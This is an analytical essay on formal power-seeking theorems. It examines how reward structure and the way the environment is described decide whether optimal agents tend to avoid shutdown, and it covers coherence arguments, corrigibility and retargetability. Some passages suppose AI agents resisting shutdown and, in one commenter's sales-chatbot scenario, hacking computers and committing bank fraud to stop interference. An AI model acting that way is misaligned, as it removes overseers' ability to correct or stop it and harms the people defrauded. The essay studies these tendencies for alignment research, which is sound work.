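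The result depends on each terminal state having the same number of buttons. With ten buttons at Shutdown and one each at A and B, shutting down would be best in ten-twelfths of the variants.

Balance can also hold without rationalisation. Suppose an agent can go from a starting state to either X or Y, the two neighbouring states in the table of returns. With state-based reward, swapping the rewards of X and Y shows that neither first move is favoured. But no such reward makes alternating between X and Y strictly best.

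### Agents without actions, and environments with chance

The proof of balance assumed that the agent keeps choosing among k actions after it shuts down. If disconnecting ends the episode, the disconnected agent has one action history and the connected agent still has four. Staying connected is then best in 4/5 of the variants, the same fraction as for observation histories. If the disconnected agent can press one more button before everything stops, it has two histories, and staying connected is best in 2/3 of the variants. This is another case in which balance fails even though every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some utility function.

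The decision to count button presses that do nothing therefore removed the tendency in the original example. The mathematics doesn't determine whether a switched-off agent's history should include such presses, because that depends on how we choose to describe the environment.

Random observations cause a different problem, because an action history includes them and the agent can't simply pick the history it likes best. The swap still works if the two branches have the same probabilities as well as the same actions, but shutting down often changes which events are random.

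Suppose the agent presses 0 or 1 just once after choosing whether to disconnect. Before the press, the screen reads "off" if the agent disconnected, or shows the result of a fair coin toss if it stayed connected. There are therefore two possible histories after disconnecting and four after staying connected, each with its own utility.

- If one history is worth 1 and the other five are worth 0, the orbit has six members. Staying connected is better in four of them, even though the agent then has only a half chance of getting the 1. Disconnecting is better in two.
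- If three histories are worth 1 and three are worth 0, the orbit has 20 members. Disconnecting is strictly better in eight, staying connected is strictly better in four, and eight are ties.

The majority changes because a disconnected agent needs only one good press to be sure of a utility of 1, while a connected agent needs a good press for each result of the coin toss. The two orbits are unbalanced in opposite directions, so neither action is favoured for most utility functions in the theorems' sense. If the disconnected agent's screen also showed the coin, the two branches would match and balance would return. Other random environments could behave differently, and the swapping argument doesn't settle them in general.

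### What coherence implies about an agent's goals

These results bear on a dispute about coherence arguments, which say that an agent with inconsistent preferences will act against its own interests. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a post by Steven Byrnes, recounts an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, in which a restaurant customer endlessly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap back. The positive argument is the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, which shows that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

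Shah, a co-author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, argues that maximising utility doesn't entail having goals in any ordinary sense. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the utility function built from its own policy. So even if a very intelligent AI would be a utility maximiser, Shah argues, its intelligence alone doesn't imply that it would dangerously pursue goals. He treats whether people are likely to build goal-directed agents as a separate question.

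Shah's argument requires only that a twitching robot's behaviour can be rationalised as maximising some utility function. A single exception refutes an entailment, so it doesn't matter whether such robots are common or rare among utility maximisers. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that entailment is the wrong test. Coherence matters if it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out.

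Turner's *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* counts the coherent preference orderings that favour staying alive. Each ordering corresponds to a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point, neither of which affects what is optimal. Relabelling the outcomes in the ordering relabels them in the utility function too. The fraction of utility functions in an orbit that favour staying alive is therefore also the fraction of the corresponding preference orderings that do.

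Suppose we start out with even odds on whether the agent in the screen example will disconnect itself. We then learn that it has coherent preferences over observation histories, and we consider every assignment of utilities to those histories equally likely. The probability that it stays connected rises from 1/2 to 4/5. If its coherent preferences are over action histories instead, the probability stays at 1/2. Turner accordingly concludes that coherence over action histories tells us nothing about what an agent will do, while coherence over outcomes is some evidence that it will keep its options open. (The post doesn't restrict the first conclusion to deterministic environments, although the swapping proof needs a restriction of that sort.)

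Shah and Turner therefore agree about action histories. Their remaining disagreement, over whether the domain of the preferences is part of a coherence argument or an extra assumption, is largely a matter of wording. I would call it an extra assumption, since the consistency axioms are the same for every domain and the figures of 4/5 and 1/2 come entirely from the choice of domain.

Grace's second objection is that an agent's actual preferences may conflict with one another, even though an observer can always find a utility function that fits its sequence of actions. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stay parked for now, but we would expect the second couple to drive off once they agree.

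In Grace's more realistic case, an assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. The user ends up paying more than at the start for no clear benefit. This exact sequence maximizes some utility function over histories. But if the assistant actually has inconsistently weighted preferences about money and gym access, then the assistant, its makers or its users have a reason to remove the inconsistency.

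Grace expects the repaired agent to resemble the original but have less internal conflict. An agent that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to want one elaborate sequence of purchases for its own sake. Grace thinks a less conflicted agent will usually pursue its goals more effectively because it wastes less effort.

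Grace's argument is a better reply to Shah than the appeal to probability alone, which fails if every utility function over action histories is equally likely. Grace gives a reason to reject that assumption: AI systems with anything like preferences probably begin by caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. But the argument rests on guesses about how agents change, and Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans, for example, have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

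Every object maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this, but argues that if modelling something as a utility maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. That seems right for the twitching robot. Its utility function is a copy of its policy, so nobody can use the function to predict a twitch without already knowing the policy.

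According to Byrnes, the missing assumption is that the preferences are about future states. Such preferences rank courses of action by how the world is after they finish, and ideally long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. The pizza customer looks foolish only if we assume he cares which pizza he ends up with. He may instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, in which case he is spending a little money on entertainment. In the comments on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Byrnes says that instrumental convergence depends only on whether preferences are purely about future states.

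The counts don't support that dividing line. Utility over observation histories can depend on every intermediate screen, not only on the future state, yet it strengthens the tendency from 2/3 to 4/5. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* makes the same objection, citing Turner's finding that preferences over trajectories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. In the screen example, the tendency disappears only when utility also distinguishes between actions that lead to the same observations.

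Byrnes's proposal doesn't depend on the general claim, however. He wants an AI that people can shut down or correct without resistance, a property known as corrigibility. He sketches an AI that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will eventually produce and on whether humans remain in control throughout. No ranking of final states can capture the second criterion, because an AI could take control away from people now and hand it back at the end. This is a single, deliberately chosen preference, so a count over all the permutations of a utility function is little evidence of whether it would work.

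Another commenter points out that earlier research on shutdown had already used preferences of this broader kind. One paper on corrigibility defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action, the complete history of its three-step scenario. Byrnes accepts the correction about the formal work, but maintains that Yudkowsky and others tend to picture powerful AI as caring only about the long-term future. He also expects future AI systems to have some preferences about the distant future, and concedes that an AI that cared only about future paperclips would make more of them than one that also cared about leaving humans in control.

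## How the description of the environment decides which case applies

How someone describes the environment partly determines whether utility depends on states, observation histories or action histories. Suppose an engineer alters the display in the screen example so that a disconnected agent sees "off 0" or "off 1", depending on what it presses, instead of "off". The presses are still useless, but a disconnected agent can now produce four observation histories, as many as a connected one. Staying connected is then best in 1/2 of the variants instead of 4/5. Turner notes that this works in general, because an observation history that includes each previous action is an action history.

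State-based reward can change in the same way, since a state can include any amount of information about the past. In every row of the table below, reward depends only on the final state, which always includes whether the agent is connected.

| What else the final state stores | Final states if disconnected | Final states if connected | Share of variants in which staying connected is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
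| Latest reading | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All readings so far | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Latest press | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| All presses so far | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the last two rows the branches also match step for step, so neither first action is favoured at any discount factor.

### Reversible dynamics

An environment's state can contain a record of the agent's actions even if nobody designed it to. Turner remarks that a fully observed environment with time-reversible dynamics is basically the action-history case. Under such dynamics, the complete state of the world at one moment determines all its earlier states, so two different pasts never lead to the same present. If every action makes some physical difference, later events can't erase that difference, and each sequence of actions leads to its own state.

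Being able to undo an action is a different property. In the 2 × 2 pixel environment, a living agent can undo any flip by repeating it. Flipping the first pixel twice therefore leaves the same image as flipping the second pixel twice, and no one can tell from the final image which the agent did. Turner and colleagues use "reversible" in a third sense, to describe two states that can each reach the other in one step. They prove that the formal power of two such states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent loses little power by moving from one to the other when γ is close to 1.

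In the discussion of Turner's post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a commenter called ofer points out an exception to Turner's remark. If several actions cause the same change, you can't tell from the resulting state which one the agent chose. This often happens after shutdown, when all of the agent's actions have the same negligible effect. Reversible physics therefore produces balance only if the agent's "useless" actions still move something.

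Suppose a paper tape inside the machine in the screen example prints every press, whether or not the agent is connected. If the agent observes the tape, there are four connected and four disconnected histories, and no tendency to stay connected. Covering the tape doesn't change how reversible the world is, but it makes the four disconnected histories look identical to the agent. A utility function over the agent's observations must then give them all the same value, so staying connected is again best in 4/5 of the variants. If utility depended on the tape itself instead of the agent's observations, covering it would change nothing, because the agent knows what it pressed.

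### Who chooses the states?

Turner wrote the post, which also appears under the title *MDPs are not subjective*, in reply to an objection from ofer. In ofer's example, a student describes every action they take in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, the environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and the student's formal power no longer depends on what they do. Formal power would seem to depend on an arbitrary decision about whether to include the blog in the state.

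Turner argues that the agent's design determines how the environment should be described. An agent receives its states in a fixed format, such as camera images or game screens, and sends out its actions in another, such as numbers that control motors. Once these formats are fixed, the environment determines which state follows which. The claim that being eaten by the red ghost in Pac-Man is secretly 5 googolplex different terminal states is therefore a factual claim about what the agent receives and what a reward function could distinguish, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

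Another commenter, Adam, replies that this only moves the choice to the format. A designer could give Pac-Man three states (the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after), and then going right would no longer lead to more options than going left. Turner concedes that there is no single correct format. The theorems give a definite prediction for each format, and Turner finds it plausible, though he doesn't assert it, that the choice won't affect the predictions much in practice. The table above gives reason to doubt this, because its four rows describe the same machine and the figures range from no tendency to four-fifths.

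### A text agent

In the standard format for language models, used in *From r to Q* (2024), the state is all the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is added to the text to form the new state. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same format with γ = 1 and reward only at the end, so a reward function amounts to a score for each finished text.

A sales agent, for example, might send three messages, each chosen from the same ten, with the transcript so far as its state. The customer's replies are predictable from the messages. One of the ten messages is an insult. If the agent sends it first, the customer closes the window, and the agent still sends its other two messages but the customer doesn't read them. After any other first message, the customer reads all three.

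Every opening message, including the insult, leads to 100 possible transcripts. If the agent remains in its final state forever and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, its formal power at γ = 1 is 1000/1001 at the start, 100/101 after one message, 10/11 after two and 1/2 at the end. Power falls as the conversation goes on, but at each stage it does not depend on what the agent has written.

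We can merge the transcripts that have the same effect on the customer. After the insult, all 100 become one, because the customer didn't read the parts that differ. We can also merge further, distinguishing transcripts only by what the customer buys. Suppose a customer who stays can end up with one of three products or with nothing, and a customer who leaves always ends up with nothing. The table compares the insult with one particular greeting, assuming that distinct outcomes have different values.

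| What reward can register | Outcomes after the insult | Outcomes after the greeting | Formal power after the insult | Formal power after the greeting | Share of variants in which greeting is strictly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole transcript | 100 | 100 | 100/101 | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Messages the customer read | 1 | 100 | 1/2 | 100/101 | 100/101 |
| What the customer bought | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |

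In the last row, the insult is never strictly better. The remaining quarter are ties, because the best outcome is that the customer buys nothing, which the agent can bring about either way. The decision trees in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* attach utility to final outcomes, so it matters there too which branches end in the same outcome.

Storing the whole transcript guarantees a tree. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calls a process history-injective if the current state identifies everything that led to it. Text generation has this property even when outside tools insert unpredictable results, as long as the text includes those results. But the tree can still be lopsided. For example, if the customer's replies were random and an insulted customer never replied, the two branches wouldn't match, as with the coin toss in the previous section.

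The tree is also uneven when the agent can stop writing. In *Hista and Numca*, a text is complete when the model produces a special end token or reaches a maximum length. If the vocabulary has two words and an end token, and the maximum length is three tokens, ending immediately gives one finished text, while starting with either word gives seven. If all 15 texts have different scores, stopping at once is best in only one of 15 variants. So even a description of the environment that contains only text can include a version of shutdown.

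### What equal power shows

In the comments on Turner's post, ofer describes a sales chatbot much like this one and notes that its formal power is constant if the state includes messages sent after the customer has left. Turner agrees and sees no problem, because in that model no kind of message helps with most goals. ofer objects that a capable enough agent might hack the customer's computer, take control of many others and stop anyone from interfering, if doing so increased its sales.

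Turner replies that an optimal policy is already as capable as possible, so greater capability can't create a tendency that the model lacks. Nothing in the model prevents the agent from adding more text, so it has no power to gain or lose. If someone could switch the agent off for writing something strange, the tree would no longer be regular, and the theorems might apply. Turner accuses ofer of calculating power in a model of pure text and then discussing incentives in a model of the real world.

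ofer then explains that the state was meant to be the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, where the agent's text simply appears at each step. If the agent made a bank send fraudulent payments, an employee could notice and shut down the hacked system. The agent could go on writing, but its text would no longer bring in the money. Turner's answer is that the extra detail doesn't matter to the count. If every sequence of messages leads to its own arrangement of atoms, the planet has the same regular tree as the transcript, and most reward functions over arrangements of atoms don't favour taking over.

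ofer's best argument is the action logger. Take any environment in which most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, and add a device that records every action and affects nothing else. The tree becomes regular and formal power becomes equal. It would be odd if such a trivial addition removed the reason to avoid shutdown.

Suppose the fork example includes a logger that records one button press, 0 or 1, which the agent makes after reaching Shutdown. An agent that waits uses its second action to choose A or B. There are now four final states instead of three: Shutdown with a 0, Shutdown with a 1, A and B. If Shutdown was originally worth 10, A 5 and B 0, a reward function that ignores the log gives both versions of Shutdown 10, so the four values are 10, 10, 5 and 0. These values can be assigned to the four states in 12 ways. Waiting is strictly better in two of them, shutting down is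 strictly better in two, and the options tie in eight.

But both versions of Shutdown have the same value in only two of those 12 arrangements. In the other ten, the reward depends on the contents of the log. If we consider only reward functions that don't depend on the log, there are again six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to Shutdown, A and B, and waiting is best in four of them. The logger enlarges the orbits by adding reward functions that depend on the log's contents, but it doesn't change what is optimal under any of those six.

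Turner makes the same point in terms of probability. A distribution that spreads reward evenly over the original states still favours avoiding shutdown after someone adds the logger, but it no longer spreads reward evenly over all the new states. Turner and ofer therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about which reward functions should count when someone says that most goals favour an action. Turner counts every reward function that can be defined on the states, while ofer would weight them by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues them, which probably favours simple ones. Turner also expects the goals people give to AI systems to be structured enough for the tendency to appear in practice, but points out that some simple reward functions depend on the log, such as one that gives a reward of 1 if the log begins with a particular sequence.

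Equal power in the transcript model shows that arbitrary scores for transcripts favour no particular opening. It is poor evidence about an agent whose reward is revenue, because which transcripts bring in money depends on customers, banks and computers, and the model leaves them out. Adding them to the model doesn't prove that fraud is the best sales strategy either, because a count over permutations doesn't show what is optimal for a single known reward function.

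### Reward that depends on the policy

Reward can also depend on actions without any log of them. In *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, a comment thread on Turner's post *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, the commenter tailcalled considers rewarding an agent for what it would do if people gave it different instructions. That reward depends on the agent's policy as well as on the state. Anyone who knows a deterministic policy can work out which action it takes in each state or after each history. So tailcalled tentatively concludes that arbitrary utility over policies and observation histories together should show no more of a tendency toward power-seeking than utility over action histories.

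The conclusion holds in the screen example. The agent could be in only one situation at step one, but in either of two at step two and any of four at step three, depending on its earlier actions. With two actions in each of these seven situations, there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, of which 64 begin by disconnecting. If each policy has its own utility, staying connected is best in half of the variants. If a policy's utility depends only on the final screen it produces, staying connected is again best in 2/3 of them.

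Such rewards are worth considering because some things people want from an AI are facts about its policy. Another commenter in the thread imagines an agent in a hallway that should go right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. If the switch always stays at R, an obedient agent and one that ignores the switch both walk right. A utility function over what actually happens must therefore score the two agents equally, whereas one over policies can score them differently.

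A narrower remedy in the same thread uses only the action history. It assigns utility 0 to any history in which the agent disables its off-switch, and a positive utility that depends on the final state to every other history. Turner calls this hacky because it explicitly singles out the bad action, and notes that manipulating people could still be optimal.

### Which differences survive shutdown

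These examples suggest testing any proposed description by asking which differences between the agent's later choices the reward can depend on, and whether shutdown erases them. If shutdown erases them, a working agent has more outcomes to choose from than one that has shut down, and the tendency appears unless chance events prevent the matching. If the differences survive shutdown, as they do with the logger, the options can balance. They can also balance if the reward can't depend on any later differences, as in Adam's three-state version of Pac-Man.

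The test explains why two similar recording devices give different results. ofer suggests that a security camera filming a robot does the same job as an action logger. Turner replies that the logger keeps recording the agent's choices even after something has blown the agent up, while a camera would show a destroyed robot doing nothing. Shutdown therefore erases the differences between those choices only when the record comes from a camera. ofer then changes the example to a robot shut in a box, where it can move but can't affect anything outside. If the state records those movements and reward can depend on them, the boxed robot may have as many outcomes to choose from as a free one, although it has lost nearly all its power in the ordinary sense.

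## Retargetability over actions, outcomes and features

The results so far mostly concern agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument requires only a decision procedure whose choice moves from one set of outcomes to another when someone permutes its parameters, such as the rewards for different outcomes. They call such a procedure retargetable.

### The definition and the proof

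Let A and B be two sets of options, and let θ be the parameters of a decision procedure. We say that θ favours A if the procedure is more likely to pick an option from A than from B. In Pac-Man, for example, A contains only death, B contains the cherry and the apple, and θ is the list of rewards for these three outcomes.

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter θ that favours A into one that favours B. A permutation maps different parameters to different parameters, so each orbit contains at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

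A procedure is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions for every member that favours A:

- Each permutation turns that member into one that favours B.
- Each result belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
- Two different permutations never give the same result, even if they start from different members.

If k members of an orbit favour A, the n permutations therefore produce nk different members that favour B. So at most 1/(n + 1) of the orbit favours A, which is the same bound as for optimal agents.

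The third condition is easy to overlook. A hypothetical Pac-Man player goes left, and dies, when the rewards for death, the cherry and the apple are (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 5), and goes right for the other three orders. Swapping death's reward with either fruit's always changes left to right. The three orders that lead left allow six such swaps, but each order that leads right comes from two of them, so the orbit splits evenly instead of having two survivals for every death. Turner and Tadepalli give a counterexample with this structure in an appendix.

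### Which procedures qualify

Utility maximisation in Pac-Man is 2-fold retargetable from death to the fruits because of the two swaps described earlier. A player who always goes left isn't retargetable, because changing the rewards never changes what the player does.

A player who always goes right satisfies the definition, because no parameter favours death and so there is nothing for a permutation to change. A player who picks one of the three endings at random also satisfies it, since two of the three are fruits. The word "retargetable" is slightly misleading, because a procedure can qualify even if its parameters have no effect.

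The parameters also don't have to be rewards. Turner and Tadepalli describe a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and results in death only if the number is 1. It is 5-fold retargetable because 1 can be swapped with each of the other five numbers.

Their most general result covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. For such procedures, n copies of A in B produce the same n-to-1 tendency as for optimal agents, again provided the exchanges leave the agent's other options unchanged. The result applies even to agents that minimise utility, and to satisficers, which choose at random among all options above some threshold.

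A satisficer with a threshold of 3 shows how weak the tendency can be. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, and death is worth 0, only the fruits pass the threshold, so the agent certainly survives. If death is worth 5 or 10, death and one fruit both pass, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. Survival is more likely than death in two of the six variants, and the other four are ties. (The caption to Turner and Tadepalli's table gives this share as two thirds, but the table's entries for the satisficer give one third.) The satisficer still meets the definition because no variant makes death more likely than survival. Averaged over the six variants, though, it dies a third of the time, as often as a maximiser does.

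### First actions in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. Turner and Tadepalli consider five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. Going down makes the player descend a ladder.

Suppose a procedure has a reward for each action in each state, and picks the first action with the highest immediate reward, as an agent with γ = 0 would. If "down" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any other action makes that action best. The procedure is therefore 4-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions. If all the rewards are different, it picks "down" in exactly one fifth of the variants.

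Turner and Tadepalli then ask what happens if the agent will die unless it goes down. The procedure considers only the reward for the first action, so the agent still avoids going down in four fifths of the variants and usually dies.

This is consistent with the theorem, because B contains more actions even though it leads to fewer futures. The pixel-flipping agent usually survived its first step because only one of 10,000 first actions was fatal, whereas here only one of five is safe.

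### Final screens in Montezuma's Revenge

Now suppose the procedure has a reward for each possible screen and maximises the reward of the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Swapping the rewards of two screens can change which screen the agent tries to reach, but its first action changes only if reaching the new screen requires a different first action.

We can compare the two procedures in a simplified version of the game with 13 possible final screens. One is the "game over" screen, two show the first room (one with its key and one without), and ten can appear only if the agent has left that room. The agent must go down first to reach any screen except "game over". If every screen has a different reward, each one has the highest reward in one thirteenth of the variants.

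| What the procedure maximises | Share of variants in which it goes down and survives |
| --- | --- |
| Reward for the first action | 1/5 |
| Reward for the final screen | 12/13 |

The screen-maximising agent also leaves the first room in at least 10/13 of the variants. In the real game, the difference between staying and leaving is much larger, because leaving gives access to other rooms and many more combinations of points and items. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the number of parameters that favour leaving is at least n times the number that favour staying, where n is the number of final screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They don't estimate n for the real game. In the simplified version, n is 10/3 rounded down, or 3, which guarantees that the agent leaves in at least 3/4 of the variants, slightly less than 10/13.

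An agent can also leave the room, come back and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving. Turner and Tadepalli count finishing on such a screen as staying, so their factor can understate how often the agent leaves but can't overstate it.

The same tendency appears if the agent picks a final screen at random and then does whatever is necessary to reach it. This is very different from pressing random buttons. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

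They list procedures that are retargetable over actions instead of final outcomes among the situations in which their results are not worrying. They call this less concerning but also less practically useful. It does seem less useful, since someone who wants an agent to fetch a sword needs to be able to choose the result, not just the first button press. Whether it is less concerning depends on the environment. If four of the five first actions had gained the agent power, the same 4-to-1 count would have favoured gaining power.

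### Rewards for a few features

Giving every screen its own reward takes an enormous number of parameters, so a designer would more likely reward a few features of the screen. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item in the agent's inventory, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. There are four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets), so the reward function has only four coefficients.

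An agent that stays in the first room can finish with one key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch, just an amulet or nothing. Swapping the key's coefficient with each of the other three gives a 3-to-1 tendency to leave. The huge ratio between the numbers of screens no longer matters, because all screens that show the same inventory have the same reward.

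The true ratio can be higher than 3 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli's list of inventories also includes a key together with a sword, which the agent can get only by leaving. If every item has a positive value, having both is better than having only a key, so an optimal agent never stays.

A reward of zero for everything causes a different problem because permuting four zeros changes nothing, so its orbit has just one member. Turner and Tadepalli note that learned policies tend to stay in the first room when they receive no reward. Because permuting the reward can't change this tendency, Turner and Tadepalli leave out the all-zero reward when they analyse learning.

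### Permuted rewards must also be plausible

The second condition for n-fold retargetability is that the permuted parameters must belong to the set under consideration. If we consider only reward functions that somebody might plausibly use, their permuted versions must be plausible too.

Suppose we exclude the Pac-Man reward function in which death is worth 5, the cherry 10 and the apple 0. Two of the remaining five functions make death best and three make a fruit best. The 2-to-1 guarantee fails because swapping death and the cherry can now produce the excluded function. The swap between death and the apple still works, so survival is still best at least as often as death.

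The condition applies only to reward functions that favour the smaller set, so the plausible set doesn't have to be closed under every permutation. Adding a function that favours survival to the plausible set can't break the guarantee, but adding one that favours death can, because its permuted versions must then be plausible too. If designers would never make death the best outcome, the condition holds trivially and an optimal agent always survives.

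This condition also explains why the tendency returns when utility can't depend on the agent's actions. In the screen example, the proof of balance swaps the utilities of four disconnected action histories with those of four connected ones. Suppose the disconnected histories are all worth 5, because they look the same on the screen, and the connected ones are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. After the swap, the disconnected histories have different values, so utility depends on useless button presses. Allowing only utility functions over what appears on the screen rules out the swapped function, so the proof of balance fails.

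### Shapes, coordinates and survival

Turner's gridworlds, small environments of connected squares, show that features can strengthen the guarantee, weaken it or remove it. In one, the agent maximises average reward. It can go left and settle on a plain square or a triangle, or go right and settle on a plain square, a circle or a star.

If each square has its own reward, there are two lasting options on the left and three on the right. Only one separate copy of the left-hand pair fits into the three on the right, so the theorem guarantees that going right is at least as good in half of the variants. (If all five rewards are different, the true share is 3/5.)

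Now suppose reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with one coefficient per shape and 0 for a plain square. The plain squares on the two sides become equivalent, which leaves a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right. Because the triangle's coefficient can be swapped with either the circle's or the star's, the guarantee rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

In this example, the triangle becomes a circle whether we swap the squares and then look up their features, or look up the features and then swap those. Turner shows that when features respect the environment's symmetry in this way, a tendency over states carries over to features.

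Using coordinates as reward features can break the symmetry. In another gridworld, the agent starts at (0, 0). Going left lets it settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it settle at (1, 0) or (1, 1). Reward is ax + by, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. The only possible permutation of the coefficients swaps a and b.

The layout looks symmetrical, but no swap of a and b turns the left-hand options into the right-hand ones. The best option on the right beats the best one on the left exactly when 2a + b is positive, so the orbits disagree:

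- If a and b are both 1, the orbit has one member, and going right is better.
- If a and b are both −1, the orbit again has one member, and going left is better.
- If the coefficients are 3 and −2, going right is better when a is 3, and going left is better when b is 3.

Neither direction is better for most coefficients, in the theorems' sense of "most". Recording the same positions differently would restore a guarantee. If the reward function had separate coefficients for steps west, east, south and north, we could swap west with east and south with north. Each direction would then be at least as good as the other in at least half of every orbit.

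Negative coefficients matter for a similar reason in the strategy game StarCraft II. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If every weight is negative, every permuted version has only negative weights too, and the agent wants to get rid of its resources. It may have no reason to avoid losing. (If it started with a huge stockpile, it might still need to build things, or defeat its opponent, before it could spend everything.)

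The simplest feature records only whether the agent is alive or dead. Suppose one lasting outcome involves death and 1,000 involve survival. If each outcome has its own reward, survival is at least as good as death in at least 1,000/1,001 of the ways to permute those rewards. If reward depends only on the feature, with one coefficient for being dead and another for being alive, swapping the coefficients turns each reward function that favors survival into one that favors death, so the ratio between the two kinds is 1 to 1.

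| What reward can depend on | Guaranteed share for the option named |
| --- | --- |
| Each square in the shape gridworld | 1/2 for going right |
| Only the shape | 2/3 for going right |
| Signed coordinates | None |
| Each of 1,001 outcomes, one of them death | 1,000/1,001 for surviving |
| Only alive or dead | 1/2 for surviving |

### Real objectives are not random

A common objection to the theorems is that nobody draws real objectives evenly from all possible reward functions. Most permutations of a simple reward, such as points for touchdowns, may be too irregular for anyone to write down.

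The argument doesn't require an even draw, although the objection is right about how people choose rewards. The matching proof also works with probabilities. Suppose that each plausible reward function that favours A has n permuted versions that favour B, that no two of these versions coincide, and that each is at least as likely as the original. Then the total probability of the functions that favour B is at least n times that of the functions that favour A.

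The tendency can survive even if the functions that favour A are individually more likely. In Pac-Man, if each of the two functions that make death best were twice as likely as each of the four that make survival best, death and survival would be equally likely. Death would become the more likely result only if that ratio were greater than two.

So anyone making this objection needs to say which variants are less likely, and why. For the items in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it is hard to see why a designer would be much more likely to value a key above a sword than the reverse. But designers aren't indifferent between death and survival. A game designer will rarely reward dying, which makes survival more likely than counting variants would suggest. A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown may deliberately reward it, which makes survival less likely.

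Thorstad gives an example of a preference that makes this kind of difference. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In terms of features, suppose an honest job brings 1 unit of money and no harm, while a robbery brings 5 units of money and 1 unit of harm. If money has a coefficient of 1 and harm has −10, the job is worth 1 and the robbery −5. Swapping the coefficients makes the job worth −10 and the robbery −49, so the job is better in both members of the orbit. If the coefficients are 1 and 2, the robbery is better in either order. Some orbits therefore favor the job and others the robbery, as with signed coordinates, so the theorem gives no reason to expect most such agents to rob banks.

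The objection is most damaging to the very large ratios. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one in a million reward functions would make Pac-Man die at once, but this assumes a separate reward for each state. If reward depends on only a handful of features, the guaranteed ratio may be 3 to 1 or 1 to 1, or there may be no guarantee. Turner expects the condition on plausible rewards to hold in the situations that matter, because people can express so many different objectives. He may be right, but the gridworlds show that having many possible objectives isn't enough. Someone also has to check which features the reward uses, what signs their coefficients can have, and whether people might actually choose the permuted rewards.

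## Cases in which a short horizon leaves the tendency in place

A low discount factor can weaken the tendency to keep options open. In the fork example, shutting down is worth R(Shutdown) per step. On the same scale, waiting is worth (1 − γ) times R(Wait) plus γ times the larger of R(A) and R(B). If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the value of waiting averages (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6. This is also the probability that waiting is optimal, because the chance that R(Shutdown) falls below a given level equals that level. The probability falls from 2/3 for a far-sighted agent, with γ near 1, to 1/2 for a myopic one, with γ near 0. This supports the common claim that short-sighted agents have little reason to keep their options open. That claim assumes that nearby rewards tend to be about as large as distant ones, and that a low γ removes all the agent's foresight.

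### When only one state pays

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in one particular state, and 0 in every other state. Discounting shrinks a distant reward, but no other state gives any reward, so the optimal agent heads for the rewarding state at any γ above 0. Turner and colleagues give an example with γ = 1/2, in which the optimal agent travels to the one rewarding state and stays there, as it would at γ = 0.01.

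In the fork example, this reward function has an orbit of five. Waiting is better if the reward is at Wait, A or B, shutting down is better if it is at Shutdown, and the choice is a tie if it is at Start. Waiting therefore wins by three to one at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. (The earlier count for average reward was two to one, because a single step at Wait doesn't affect the long-run average.)

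The result is different when one state has reward −1 and the others have reward 0. A penalty at Shutdown favours waiting, and a penalty at Wait favours shutting down. A penalty at A or B doesn't affect the choice, because the agent can go to the other one. So one placement of the penalty favours waiting and one favours shutting down, again at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

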